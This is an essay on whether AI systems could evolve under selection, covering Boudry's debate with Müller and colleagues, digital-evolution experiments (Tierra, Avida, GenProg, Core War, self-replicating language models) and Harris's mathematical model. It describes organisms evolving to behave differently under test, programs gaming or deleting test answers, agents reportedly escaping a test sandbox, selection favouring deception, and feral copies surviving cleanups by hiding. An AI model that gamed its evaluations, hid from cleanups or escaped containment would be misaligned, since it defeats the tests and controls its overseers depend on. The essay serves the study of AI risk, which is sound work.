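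In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and his co-authors suggest that the point at which AI can evolve toward greater complexity without further help may be more critical than the point at which it reaches human-level intelligence. Viruses cause a great deal of harm without thinking, and the co-authors suggest that evolving AI systems, too, could be dangerous long before they match human thinking.

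The authors see some current research moving toward the ecosystem scenario. One example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model rewrite it, and tests whether the new version is useful. Successful agents can then help produce better ones. Boudry objects that people wrote the tests, so an agent reproduces mostly by fixing software bugs and solving programming problems as its designers wanted. He compares the system to a corn breeder, a comparison he credits to the AI model Claude. His objection holds as long as the tests measure what the designers want. If an agent found a way to score well without doing the work, it would multiply as fast as one that did the work.

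### Clever animals and many breeders

Müller and colleagues' best argument against the comparison with livestock is that AI developers select for intelligence, which narrows the kind of intelligence gap that lets people control animals. Boudry answers with the example of chess programs, which people have spent decades selecting for strength. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control.

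Chess programs show that a system can be capable without wanting power. But they can only play chess, whereas an agent that writes software and talks to customers has skills it could use against its supervisors. Even if the agent had no wish to dominate anyone, those skills would make a mistake in its goals harder to correct.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that anyone controls the breeding. They think it looks more like ecology than farming when thousands of hobbyists and companies can modify a freely published model. Boudry replies that domestication usually worked this way too. Countless medieval farmers shaped their crops, often without meaning to, and nobody centrally planned dog breeds. He adds that many breeders with different tastes should pull AI in different directions, making it less likely that all systems converge on one selfish type.

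This is a good reply to the idea that selfishness is an attractor, but it depends on how much the breeders' tastes differ. Dogs vary widely in size and coat, yet most are friendly to their owners because most owners want that. If nearly all AI customers prefer products that seem reliable, the tendency to conceal errors could spread in every lineage, even if the products differ in other ways.

Müller and colleagues also object that even if a developer selects AI systems for docility, its customers may not. Social media platforms may prefer versions that hold people's attention, and criminals may prefer versions that evade filters. Boudry accepts this but blames the people involved, as he would blame tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. Müller and colleagues respond by asking who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to contain more of its main drug. Both sides expect harm,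 so much of this disagreement is about words, but it does affect the remedy. A government can fine a tobacco company, but if no particular seller were responsible, it would have to change what the whole market rewards.

### Testing and deception

Boudry condensed his objections into a letter to PNAS, arguing that the authors had overstated how close the danger is. Müller and colleagues replied on July 2, 2026, that people can judge a very complex AI system only by its behavior and may therefore miss rare but catastrophic failures.

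If a failure occurs once in a million tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has only about a 1% chance of seeing it. If customers then give the system 100 million tasks a day, the failure will happen about 100 times a day. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that people probably won't understand what goes on inside AI systems and that this carries some risk, but says the same was true of dog breeding. A hidden flaw in an AI model can do harm on a larger scale, though, because every copy of the model has it, while a dog can bite only the people near it.

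The two sides disagree more sharply about deception. Boudry says that in nature, deception benefits the deceiver. A moth with misleading wing patterns gets eaten less often, so the genes for those patterns become more common. A language model in use gains nothing comparable by fooling someone. He thinks it produces lies because it learned from human writing, which contains a lot of lying, just as it can declare love without feeling it. Developers also retrain models that deceive people, which should make the trait rarer.

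Müller and colleagues answer that deception gives an AI system leverage over people whether it came from evolution or from training. A system able to act on its own could use this leverage to gain new abilities, including the ability to reproduce with variation. They are right that the origin makes little difference to a victim, since a program imitating a con man can still trick someone into revealing a password. But the origin matters to the claim that evolution will make AI steadily more deceptive. For that to happen, deceptive versions would have to leave more successors than honest ones over many generations, which researchers could measure.

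AI systems have copied themselves in experiments, but Müller and colleagues accept that evolution did not produce this ability. A reader of Boudry's essay pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The incident counts against assuming that developers can always contain their systems. But an evolving population would also need copies that differed, multiplied and passed on whatever had helped them escape, and the reader mentions no such copies.

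### If some AI systems went feral

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems that reproduce without human supervision and compete for money and computing time would be a grave danger. Boudry thinks it plausible that some will eventually escape human control, either by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. Müller and his co-authors warn that attempts to destroy such systems could make them more resistant, as antibiotics have done with bacteria.

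Suppose a million feral copies are running, and 100 of them are good at hiding. A cleanup destroys 99.9% of the ordinary copies but only 10% of the hiders, which leaves about 1,000 ordinary copies and 90 hiders. If the survivors multiply back to a million and defenders repeat the cleanup, about 900 ordinary copies and 74,000 hiders remain. In two rounds, the hiders' share has risen from one in 10,000 to almost 99%. Defenders could prevent this only by destroying every copy or by changing their methods faster than the copies adapt.

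Boudry expects a long arms race with feral AI. Hackers and antivirus companies have fought one for decades without a catastrophe, and in nature parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need their hosts, whereas feral AI might need only computers and electricity. Boudry notes that humans drove several large species to extinction in the late Pleistocene, but argues that feral AI would have to compete with domesticated AI on people's side. This is reassuring if the domesticated systems are reliable and at least as capable as the feral ones, which is part of the dispute.

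A reader of the earlier essay also argued that escaped AI might stay friendly because it would start with traits that people had selected. The reader compared it to feral dogs, which still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them because they descend from animals that people shaped. Starting with such traits would delay any shift toward selfishness, but selection could eventually remove friendliness if it no longer helped the systems multiply.

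Boudry and Friederich add that intelligent AI systems might plan their own evolution, a case Harris has modeled mathematically, and that this wouldn't be blind selection either. But it wouldn't necessarily be safer, because by Boudry and Friederich's own test what matters is who controls reproduction, and people would no longer control it.

### Facts and caution

Researchers could settle several of these disagreements by studying whether more capable agents are harder to correct, how many dangerous faults tests miss, and whether deceptive models leave more successors than honest ones. The two sides would still disagree about what to do in the meantime.

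Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that this way of thinking ignores the benefits of new technology. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of premature deaths from fossil fuel air pollution.

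The words "cost-effective" already address part of Boudry's objection, because a measure that does more harm than good is not cost-effective. But Müller and colleagues go further than the declaration. They write that because some experts think society could collapse, the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. Under their rule, governments would still have to plan for collapse if everyone agreed that the chance of it was 1%, while Boudry would ask what the plan cost.

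Boudry accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks might justify an exception, so he mainly doubts the experts. He thinks many AI researchers don't understand what it takes for a system to have goals of its own, and that psychologists and biologists know more about this. That complaint is weaker against this trio, because two of them are evolutionary biologists.

The authors also asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry replied that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while people have always controlled the development of AI. The authors answered that their point was that people already knew how new diseases could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have reduced the risk. Boudry doubts that virologists knew all the routes, but he agrees that a ban on markets selling exotic animals would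 have been sensible.

### Measuring whether AI can evolve

The PNAS article proposes that governments control how AI systems replicate and what they pass on, and change what selection rewards. It calls for a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and Boudry supports this ban. The ban's drawbacks are small compared with its possible benefits, so people who disagree about precaution can still favor it. The article also proposes treating certain ways of modifying models as genetic material, including adapters (small add-ons that change how a model behaves), further training, and merging several models into one.

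*Robot Evolution* proposes similar controls for robots that reproduce. Only central facilities would be able to build new robots, so people could count them, test them and shut down production if something went wrong. These controls are much easier to apply to robots, which need factories, than to software, which people can copy onto any suitable computer.

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't apply such controls until they can tell which systems can evolve. They want an "evolvability risk assessment" that checks for five properties. The table applies their list to a simple chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations and to the Darwin Gödel Machine.

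| Property | Simple chatbot | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies or versions by itself | No, the company starts each copy | Yes, within the experiment |
| Passes on changes, such as memories or code | No | Yes, agents inherit code |
| Produces variation | No | Yes, a language model rewrites the agents |
| Faces selection | Yes, from customers | Yes, from programming tests |
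| Can act on the outside world | Very little | Depends on what the researchers allow |

The chatbot faces selection, but it doesn't produce or pass on variants by itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine has four of the five properties, even though people wrote its tests. Rana and Singh count tests, profits and success at evading controls as sources of selection. Their list therefore shows whether a system can evolve, but not who directs its evolution, which Boudry would consider the more important question.

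Rana and Singh's conditions for releasing a system partly fill this gap. An agent may not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision. Developers must run agents in a confined environment, keep independent logs of risky actions, test in advance whether an agent can be shut down in unfamiliar situations, and be able to revoke every version. Rana and Singh call these conditions thresholds, but most are prohibitions or duties without numbers. An assessor would still have to decide how much memory an agent may keep, or how many versions it may produce, before it counts as evolving.

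They would also make developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and modifications. If inspectors found that one AI bookkeeper was hiding mistakes, they could use the records to look for the same fault in its descendants. A criminal who released a self-copying agent wouldn't keep such records. Rana and Singh's requirement that developers digitally sign each version could help, but only if the companies that rent out computers refused to run unsigned agents.

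## Evolution experiments with self-copying and competing programs

Müller and colleagues support their warning with digital organisms that evolved into parasites inside closed computer worlds. The best known of these worlds is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Researchers have since run many experiments in which programs copy themselves, vary and compete for memory or processor time. These experiments can show whether selection produces parasites or cheating on tests, and whether separate runs give similar results. But because researchers choose the mutation rates, lifespans and rules of competition, the experiments can't show how quickly any of this would happen among commercial AI systems.

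### Parasites in Tierra

Ray started with a single 80-instruction program that could only copy itself, and put it in a simulated memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The program measures its own length by finding the markers at its two ends, reserves a block of memory of that size, and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Each copy gets its own simulated processor. Once the memory is about 80% full, Tierra starts deleting programs, roughly oldest first, although programs that cause many errors go sooner. Random changes to the code create variation. A program is fit if it leaves many copies before Tierra deletes it, since there is no separate score or target.

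In Tierra, a single changed bit could create a parasite. In one case, the change turned a marker in the middle of the program into the marker for its end. The program then measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only those, leaving out the copying routine. Its offspring had no code for copying themselves, so they used the copying routine of any complete program nearby, which was possible because programs in Tierra can run each other's code but not overwrite it. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, which would have taken Ray's laptop less than an hour.

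Parasites multiplied until complete programs became scarce, then declined because most of them had no copying routine within reach. Some programs with 79 instructions evolved resistance, but a 51-instruction parasite later overcame it. Other programs captured the processors of parasites that ran their code and used those processors to copy themselves. These "hyper-parasites" drove the ordinary parasites to extinction. The programs that took over next had 61 instructions and could copy themselves only next to similar neighbors. Their dominance lasted until 27-instruction cheaters lodged between the neighbors and exploited them.

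Parasites could also preserve variety. When Ray put complete programs of 20 sizes together without mutation, only the eight smallest sizes remained after 30 million instructions. When he added one kind of parasite, 16 sizes, including the parasite, remained after a run of similar length.

Ray set no goal for the programs in Tierra, but his rule for sharing processor time was part of the fitness function. Small parasites flourished when the rule favored short programs, but when it favored long ones, programs usually grew to several hundred instructions, and in one run to more than 23,000. Parasites also needed access to their neighbors' code, so Tierra is good evidence that selection can produce parasites where programs can freely use others' resources, but weaker evidence about a world in which owners can restrict access to their computers. Ray ran everything on a simulated computer partly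 because he feared that programs evolving in real machine code might become viruses that would be hard to eradicate.

### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written program that copies itself. Each organism has a private memory, so parasites cannot work as they did in Tierra. Avida gives extra processor time to organisms that perform certain calculations. An organism's fitness is the speed at which it copies itself, so the extra time makes it fitter.

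*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who work with such systems. In one, Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms cope with harmful mutations, and he needed to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

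Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria discovered that he had been using the same inputs in every test, and that the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. In the main environment, they copied faster than their ancestors. He then made the test inputs as random as those in the main environment. Organisms then evolved to perform the rewarded calculations only some of the time, and one that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying speeds along each lineage and deleting any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

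The random strategy worked because the system tested an organism only when it mutated, so it never tested exact copies of a mutant that had passed. Such a test can remove half of a faster variant's founders without slowing the growth of the rest. In the example of two programs growing by 10% and 11% per cycle, halving the faster one's starting share would add only about 77 cycles to the 1,016 it needs to reach 99%.

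Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI system would pretend to be harmless in order to survive only if it was already selfish. Ofria's organisms had no desires at all, yet they evolved to behave differently under test because his test gave an advantage to mutants that did. But the organisms were also copying themselves, mutating and repeatedly facing the same kind of test. Testing one model and releasing it creates no such selection pressure, though a developer might create it by testing thousands of variants and building the next generation from those that pass.

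Programs can also exploit a fitness function that people have chosen with care. GenProg evolves repairs to faulty software, and a program's fitness is the number of tests it passes. When researchers gave GenProg a broken sorting program, it evolved a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, one program deleted the files containing the correct answers, and a flaw in the test then gave every program a perfect score. But Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't tell from their collection how often tests fail. They also report that GenProg eventually repaired programs properly when given better tests.

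### Self-copying code from random programs

Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, started without a self-copying program. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes, in a version of Brainfuck, a very simple programming language. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair into one 128-byte program, ran it, and separated the halves again. Programs could change their own bytes and their partner's as they ran. The researchers set no fitness function, and the number of programs stayed fixed, so code could become common only by replacing other code.

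In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying code took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Turning off random mutation made little difference. But when the researchers placed one working replicator in a fresh random soup, its descendants took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Another program can easily overwrite a lone replicator. The calculation with 10% and 11% growth leaves out this risk, which is greatest when the fitter variant has only one copy.

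The programming language mattered even more. In a version of Forth, self-copying code took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, it never arose by chance, even after billions of executions. Replicators that the researchers planted could spread there, but the shortest one they managed to write was 60 bytes long.

The 2024 paper credited the rise of replicators mostly to programs modifying themselves and each other. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on the earlier paper, doubt this. They built a detector that recognizes a replicator before it takes over. With interacting programs, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million tested programs on average. With completely random programs it took 29 million, but with random programs in which about half the bytes were instructions, it took 450,000.

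Knierim and colleagues also let programs mutate without interacting, changing bytes about as often as interaction would. They needed between 0.5 and 1.9 million programs to find a replicator with their best mix of bytes, which they designed around what a replicator needs, and between 200 and 950 million with all bytes equally likely. Random mutation therefore beats interaction only if someone supplies a favorable mix. A takeover still requires interaction, because a program can only copy itself over programs it interacts with.

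### Rounds of Core War

In Core War, a programming game from 1984, programs called warriors share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior wins by making its opponents crash, for instance by putting in their path an instruction that stops whatever runs it. Some warriors scatter these instructions, called bombs, through memory, some copy themselves into many places, and some locate their opponents before attacking.

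In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 mini to evolve warriors. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place. Biologists use her name for the idea that species must keep adapting because their rivals do.

A warrior's fitness in a battle with N warriors and T time steps is

F = sum of (N / T) × (1 / number of warriors still running),

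counting only the steps at which the warrior itself is still running. In a two-warrior battle, both score 1 if neither crashes. If one crashes halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5. A warrior defeats another if it scores higher in a one-on-one battle, averaged over 20 simulations with different starting positions.

As a baseline, the researchers evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 human-written warriors, with 1,000 steps of rewriting and testing for each. Of the human warriors, 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one specialist. But the average specialist defeated or tied only 27.9% of them, so most specialists did poorly against warriors other than the one they had evolved to beat. Warriors that the language model wrote at the first attempt defeated only 1.7% on average.

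The main experiment used rounds:

1. Start with one human-written warrior.
2. Evolve a new warrior that does as well as possible against it.
3. Keep both as opponents, unchanged, and evolve a third that does well against them together.
4. Continue in the same way, adding each round's champion to the opponents.

Within a round, the search keeps a grid of warriors, sorted by how many parallel processes they start and how much of the memory they use. At each step, the language model rewrites a warrior from the grid, and the new version takes over its square if it scores higher than the warrior already there. Warriors compete for a square only with others of the same type, so an unusual design can survive long enough to improve. When the researchers replaced the grid with a single square, the search produced weaker warriors.

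Kumar and colleagues carried out 96 independent runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. They analyzed 1,920 grids from these runs, which works out to 20 rounds per run. They also varied the number of past champions a new warrior had to face, from one to ten.

### Similar scores, different code

Kumar and colleagues tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in their evolution, and tracked three measures.

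| Measure | How they calculated it | Change over the rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | Share of the 317 human warriors that a champion defeats or ties | Rose |
| Behavior | List of a champion's fitness scores against each human warrior | Became more alike across runs |
| Code | Numerical summary of the program text, produced by another AI model | Stayed about as varied across runs |

Warriors that had faced only earlier champions also became better at beating opponents they had not faced. One of the best defeated 80% of the human-written warriors and tied with another 4%. Runs with different starting points grew more similar, which the researchers suggest reflects a universal attractor in behavior.

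But the convergence was weak. It did not appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by pooling many runs. The differences shrank roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so after the first ten rounds, it would take until round 100 to shrink them by the same amount again. Champions also changed less from round to round as each run went on, but this is partly a result of the design, because adding a tenth opponent changes the competition less than adding a second.

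"Behavior" here means a warrior's list of results. If one warrior beat everybody by bombing and another by copying itself, their lists would look much alike even though they fought in different ways. Some of the convergence may therefore show only that the warriors were all getting better. The measure of code has the opposite weakness, because two programs that work the same way can look different if their labels and comments differ. It still captures something about how well programs fight, since the researchers used it to predict 46% of the variation in generality.

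All the runs used the same language model, but its biases probably don't explain why the champions had similar results. Those biases should have affected the code at least as much as the results, and the code did not converge.

When new warriors faced only the latest champion, many sets of three formed a rock-paper-scissors cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When they faced as many as ten past champions, there were 77% fewer cycles. A population in such a cycle has no single best type to evolve toward. Markets often resemble the version with one opponent, because failed products tend to disappear and a new product has to beat only those still on sale.

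Earlier experiments also produced runs that were similar in some ways and different in others. For example, Lehman and colleagues describe an Avida experiment that tested whether organisms would evolve the ability to tell if two numbers are equal, the hardest calculation available.

| Experiment | What counted as fitness | What separate runs had in common | How they differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra, with no advantage for any size | Leaving copies before deletion | In several long runs, programs of about 80 instructions gave way to programs of 400 to 800 | The change came after anywhere from 178 million to 1.44 billion instructions |
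| Avida, comparing numbers | Copying speed, with extra processor time for calculations | About half the populations evolved the ability | Each used different code, from 17 to 43 instructions |
| Random Brainfuck programs | No set rule; code spread by replacing other code | Self-copying code took over in 40% of 1,000 runs | Some takeovers came almost at once, others after thousands of rounds |
| Core War | Surviving and outlasting opponents | Scores grew more alike over 96 runs | Code stayed varied |

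In the Avida and Core War experiments, fitness depended on what a program achieved, and many different programs could achieve the same thing. Similarly, competing AI systems might all come to hide their mistakes while having little in common internally. But Core War rewards only survival and the destruction of rivals, and it has no customers who might prefer a harmless program. The similar scores of its winning programs are therefore weak evidence of whether AI companies would end up with similar products.

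### Language models that train their own offspring

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built small language models that reproduce, unlike the language model in Core War, which rewrites the competitors. Given a fixed phrase, each model writes out a 1,791-byte text that serves as its genome. A computer runs this text as a program, which builds a new model and trains it on the same text until the new model can write it out too. The models choose each character by probability, so they sometimes make copying errors, which are the mutations. Fitness is the average number of offspring that can themselves reproduce.

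Hintze followed one lineage for three generations and produced 20 offspring in each. Of the 60 offspring, 43 were exact copies, and the mutations in the other 17 were all fatal, because nearly any change to the program broke it. He then added to the genome a long comment, which the computer copies but never runs. One offspring had a miscopied word in its comment and could still reproduce. All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

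These first lineages show heredity, but they are too few to show whether separate populations end up alike. In further experiments, selection improved the models and adapted them to narrow niches. The genome drifted in the parts that selection didn't act on.

Hintze also asked nine leading language models to write a genome of this kind. Five succeeded, and their genomes produced offspring and grandchildren. Two of seven mid-sized models that anyone can download also succeeded, but none of the 18 mostly smaller models he ran locally did. A request to Claude Opus 5.5 triggered its provider's content filter, even though the same model had written all the genomes for the main experiments as Hintze's coding assistant.

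Writing a tiny replicator is much easier than getting a capable model to reproduce by teaching its offspring. When Hintze tried this with a small language model, the offspring inherited the genome almost exactly but only part of the knowledge, and the process took billions of tokens and days of computing. He concludes that reproduction by teaching is still too demanding for large models and that the secret spread of a current model would be easy to detect, although better hardware and algorithms could change this.

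Copying the file that contains a model's trained network takes far fewer resources but produces no variation, and selection may push populations toward such exact copying. In Hintze's experiments, selection lowered mutation rates, and unlike any living organism, a language model can reduce its own rate to zero. Lehman and colleagues describe a similar result in earlier digital organisms, which could evolve their own mutation rates and turned off mutation completely. This helped them in the short run, because most mutations are harmful, but it stopped them from adapting.

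## A mathematical model of AI systems that design their successors

Kenneth Harris's paper of April 2026 models a population of AI systems that design their successors, while people decide how much computing power each design gets. Such systems would choose the changes to their successors' code, well or badly, whereas the mutations in Hintze's self-copying language models were accidents and mostly fatal. Harris asks whether the systems would become fitter over time, and whether fitter systems would be better for people.

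The mathematical model describes a possible future. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into two parts. For a trait z and fitness w, with average fitness W,

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / W + E(w × Δz) / W

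The first part is the selection term. Its covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second part is the transmission term. Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and the average of its offspring. E is an average over all parents, and the factor w gives more weight to those with many offspring.

The trait can be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is zero if everyone is equally fit and positive otherwise, so the selection term never lowers average fitness. If offspring are on average as fit as their parents, the transmission term is zero and average fitness cannot fall. Ronald Fisher reached a similar conclusion in 1930 with his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Price later argued that Fisher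 meant only the direct effect of selection, not the total change in fitness.

Suppose there are two programs, with fitness 1 and 3. Average fitness is 2 and the variance is 1, so the selection term is 1/2. The first program leaves one successor and the second leaves three. If all four successors are as fit as their parents, the new average is (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 2.5, as the equation predicts. But if the fitter program is a poor designer and its three successors each have fitness 1, the new average is 1. Selection still contributed +0.5, but transmission contributed (1 × 0 + 3 × (−2)) / 4 = −1.5.

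### From random mutation to a tree of designs

Transmission matters in biology too. Harris describes a case where random mutations scatter offspring around a fitness peak. If the peak is narrow, many offspring land on the low ground around it. With suitable numbers, a population on a narrow peak multiplies each generation by only half the fitness at its summit, while a population on a broad peak multiplies by three quarters of the fitness at its own. The population on the broad peak then outgrows the other even if the narrow peak is 40% higher. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest".

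Harris replaces random DNA mutations, which later mutations can roughly undo, with a directed tree of programs. Each program is a point on the tree, and lines lead from it to the successors it might propose, each with its own probability. No line leads back to an earlier program, so an unchanged copy of a program counts as a new point with the same fitness. People set each program's fitness, which is in effect the number of successors they are willing to run. For example, a program with fitness 3 that proposes design A two-thirds of the time and design B one-third of the time leaves an average of two successors with design A and one with design B.

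In this model, people control how many successors a program has, but not what those successors are like. The transmission term therefore depends on how well programs design their successors. It could be strongly positive or strongly negative for many generations, and the tree itself makes neither more likely.

### Lineage exponents

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how its lineage will do. For example, suppose two lineages each start with one program. Lineage P has fitness 2 in the first generation and 1 afterwards, while lineage Q has fitness 1 in the first generation and 1.5 afterwards.

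| Generation | Size of P | Size of Q | Q's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 43% |
| 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 53% |
| 10 | 2 | 38 | 95% |
| 20 | 2 | 2,217 | 99.9% |

Q leads from the third generation. Harris captures this with the lineage exponent, the value that the t-th root of a lineage's size approaches as the number of generations, t, increases. For P, the tenth root of 2 is about 1.07 and the hundredth root about 1.007, so the exponent is 1 and P's good first generation makes no difference in the long run. For Q, the corresponding roots are about 1.44 and 1.49, and the exponent is 1.5.

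The exponent is the geometric mean, across generations, of the lineage's average fitness. A lineage whose fitness alternates between 2 and 0.5 has an arithmetic mean fitness of 1.25, but its exponent is 1 because each doubling is followed by a halving.

Developers of self-improving software have run into the same problem in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the coding agents mentioned earlier, which rewrite their own code while the underlying language model stays the same. The program chooses parents mainly by their scores on programming tests, with a preference for agents with few offspring. In 80 rounds it raised the score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, from 20% to 50%. It also did better than a version that always built on the latest agent, because it kept every working agent, and a mediocre one could lead to an improvement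 much later.

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that codes better will also be better at rewriting itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system surveyed in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), doesn't rely on that assumption. It judges an agent by the pooled test results of all its descendants, which is closer to a lineage exponent than the agent's own score is. But it can only count descendants that already exist, while Harris's exponent describes an unlimited future. At the second generation, even a count of descendants would have favored P.

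A lineage's exponent can fall from parent to child but never rise. A program's descendants include all of its child's descendants, so the whole family can't grow more slowly in the long run than one of its branches. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter and one less fit, and each change in fitness is half as large as the one before. The first program has fitness 1, and its successors have 1.5 and 0.5. Descendants of the fitter successor can approach a fitness of 2, but descendants of the other can never exceed 1. After enough generations, nearly all programs descend from an unbroken line of fitter successors.

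Comparing exponents doesn't always settle which lineage wins. One lineage might have a constant fitness of 1, while another has fitness 1/2, then 2/3, then 3/4, and so on. Both exponents are 1, but the second lineage shrinks to 1/2, 1/3, then 1/4 of its starting size, and its share approaches zero. Some lineages have no exponent. If fitness switches between 1 and 2, and each period is vastly longer than all the earlier ones together, the running geometric mean keeps rising and falling without settling on one value. Harris then uses the highest and lowest values that the mean keeps returning to. A lineage is sure to take over only if its lowest such value is above its rivals' highest. Otherwise, the rivals may repeatedly regain share.

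### When fitness rises

Without further assumptions, fitness does not necessarily rise. If every program designs only worse successors, the highest fitness in the population falls in every generation. Selection may still raise the average for a time by favoring the fitter lines, but never above that falling maximum. Harris considers two conditions that prevent this. Both involve a fixed minimum chance, η (eta), and the highest fitness that any reachable program has or approaches, f*.

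| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Only the tree | Fitness can fall to arbitrarily low levels |
| Every program has at least a chance η of leaving a successor as fit as itself or fitter, and f* is finite | Long-run growth per generation is at least η × f*, but average fitness may keep swinging |
| Every program has at least a chance η of leaving a locked copy, and f* is finite | Average fitness approaches f*, and so do nearly all programs |
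| Locked copies, but no upper limit on fitness | Average fitness reaches ever higher values, but a large share of programs may still be failures |

The guarantee in the second row comes from counting only successors that are at least as fit as their parents. If a program has fitness f, this part of its family multiplies by at least η × f in each generation, and the whole family is at least as large as this part. The guarantee can be weak. With f* = 3 and η = 1/2, the long-run growth factor is at least 1.5 per generation, but with η = 1/10 the lower bound is 0.3, which would allow the population to shrink. Average fitness may also never settle, for instance if a steady main line keeps producing side branches that die at once in one generation and linger in the next.

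A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only exact copies of itself. Suppose f* is 2 and η is 5%, and call the locked copies with fitness above 1.95 the fitter locked copies. Programs with fitness of 1.95 or less multiply by at most 1.95 per generation. Unlocked programs with fitness above 1.95 turn at least 5% of their successors into fitter locked copies, so each has at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 other successors. If one of the fitter locked copies has fitness 1.98, the ratio of its descendants to all programs that aren't fitter locked copies rises by at least 1.5% per generation. Once that ratio is 1 to 99, the fitter locked copies need at most about 600 generations to make up 99% of the population. The same reasoning works for any threshold closer to 2, so fitness concentrates at the maximum, f*.

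The theorem puts no limit on how many generations the programs take to find a design with fitness 1.98. It also concerns only fitness, so two populations could both end up near 2 with completely different code, much as the Core War champions had similar scores but different programs. Finally, f* is the highest fitness reachable from the first program, so in the tree with two successors, a population that starts from the better branch approaches 2 and one that starts from the worse branch approaches 1. Harris's ceiling is therefore an attractor only for populations that can reach the same best designs, and in a one-way tree a population can easily lose access to them.

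Without a ceiling, a breakthrough can be so much fitter than its predecessors that its successors outnumber all the locked copies made before it. If 90% of those successors are useless, nearly 90% of the population is useless, until the next breakthrough repeats the process. Harris doesn't know whether average fitness can keep returning to low levels in this case. Computers and electricity are limited, so a ceiling seems more realistic in the long run, though a series of rapid improvements could look like unbounded growth for some time.

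People control the computing power, so they could provide the locked copies themselves by keeping old versions running unchanged. In the example, these copies would take up at least 5% of each generation. Keeping a locked copy as fit as it was is harder, because users may leave a five-year-old AI model for a newer one even though its code hasn't changed.

### Fitness, usefulness and deception

High fitness benefits people only if fit programs are also useful. Harris proves that if the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with their fitness and stays within limits, the population's expected usefulness approaches that of programs at the fitness ceiling. This is not very reassuring if one bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a population of a million in which 99.999% of programs are close to the ceiling still has ten that are not.

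Harris then supposes that fitness is a sum,

f = u + d,

where u comes from what a program can really do, and d comes from deceiving the people who judge it. Say u can be at most 2 and d at most 0.5, and some reachable programs come close to both limits at once. The ceiling is then 2.5. If locked copies bring average fitness to 2.49, deception must contribute at least 0.49 on average, because capability can't contribute more than 2. The population becomes as capable as it can be and as deceptive as it can be.

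This conclusion holds even if no program wants to deceive and deception brings only a small advantage. If d could be at most 0.001, it would still eventually approach that maximum. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that systems that only look safe under evaluation can outcompete both safe systems, which are at a disadvantage because of what safety requires, and openly unsafe ones, which evaluators remove.

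But this result assumes that a program can add deception without losing much capability. If deceiving well required giving up 0.6 of its capability, the best deceiver would reach 1.4 + 0.5 = 1.9, the best honest program would reach 2, and selection would favor honesty. Inspectors can produce the same outcome by penalizing deception, as in the example of AI bookkeepers that cover up their mistakes. Harris's result therefore applies to deception that sacrifices little capability and is seldom caught. The formula can't settle the wider dispute over whether AI systems in general would become selfish.

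### Rewarding objective performance

Harris tentatively advises taking human judgment out of the fitness function. If automated tests determined which programs got computing power, a program would gain nothing by fooling a person. He accepts that programs might still score well without being useful (reward hacking), but thinks that selection for deceiving people in particular would disappear.

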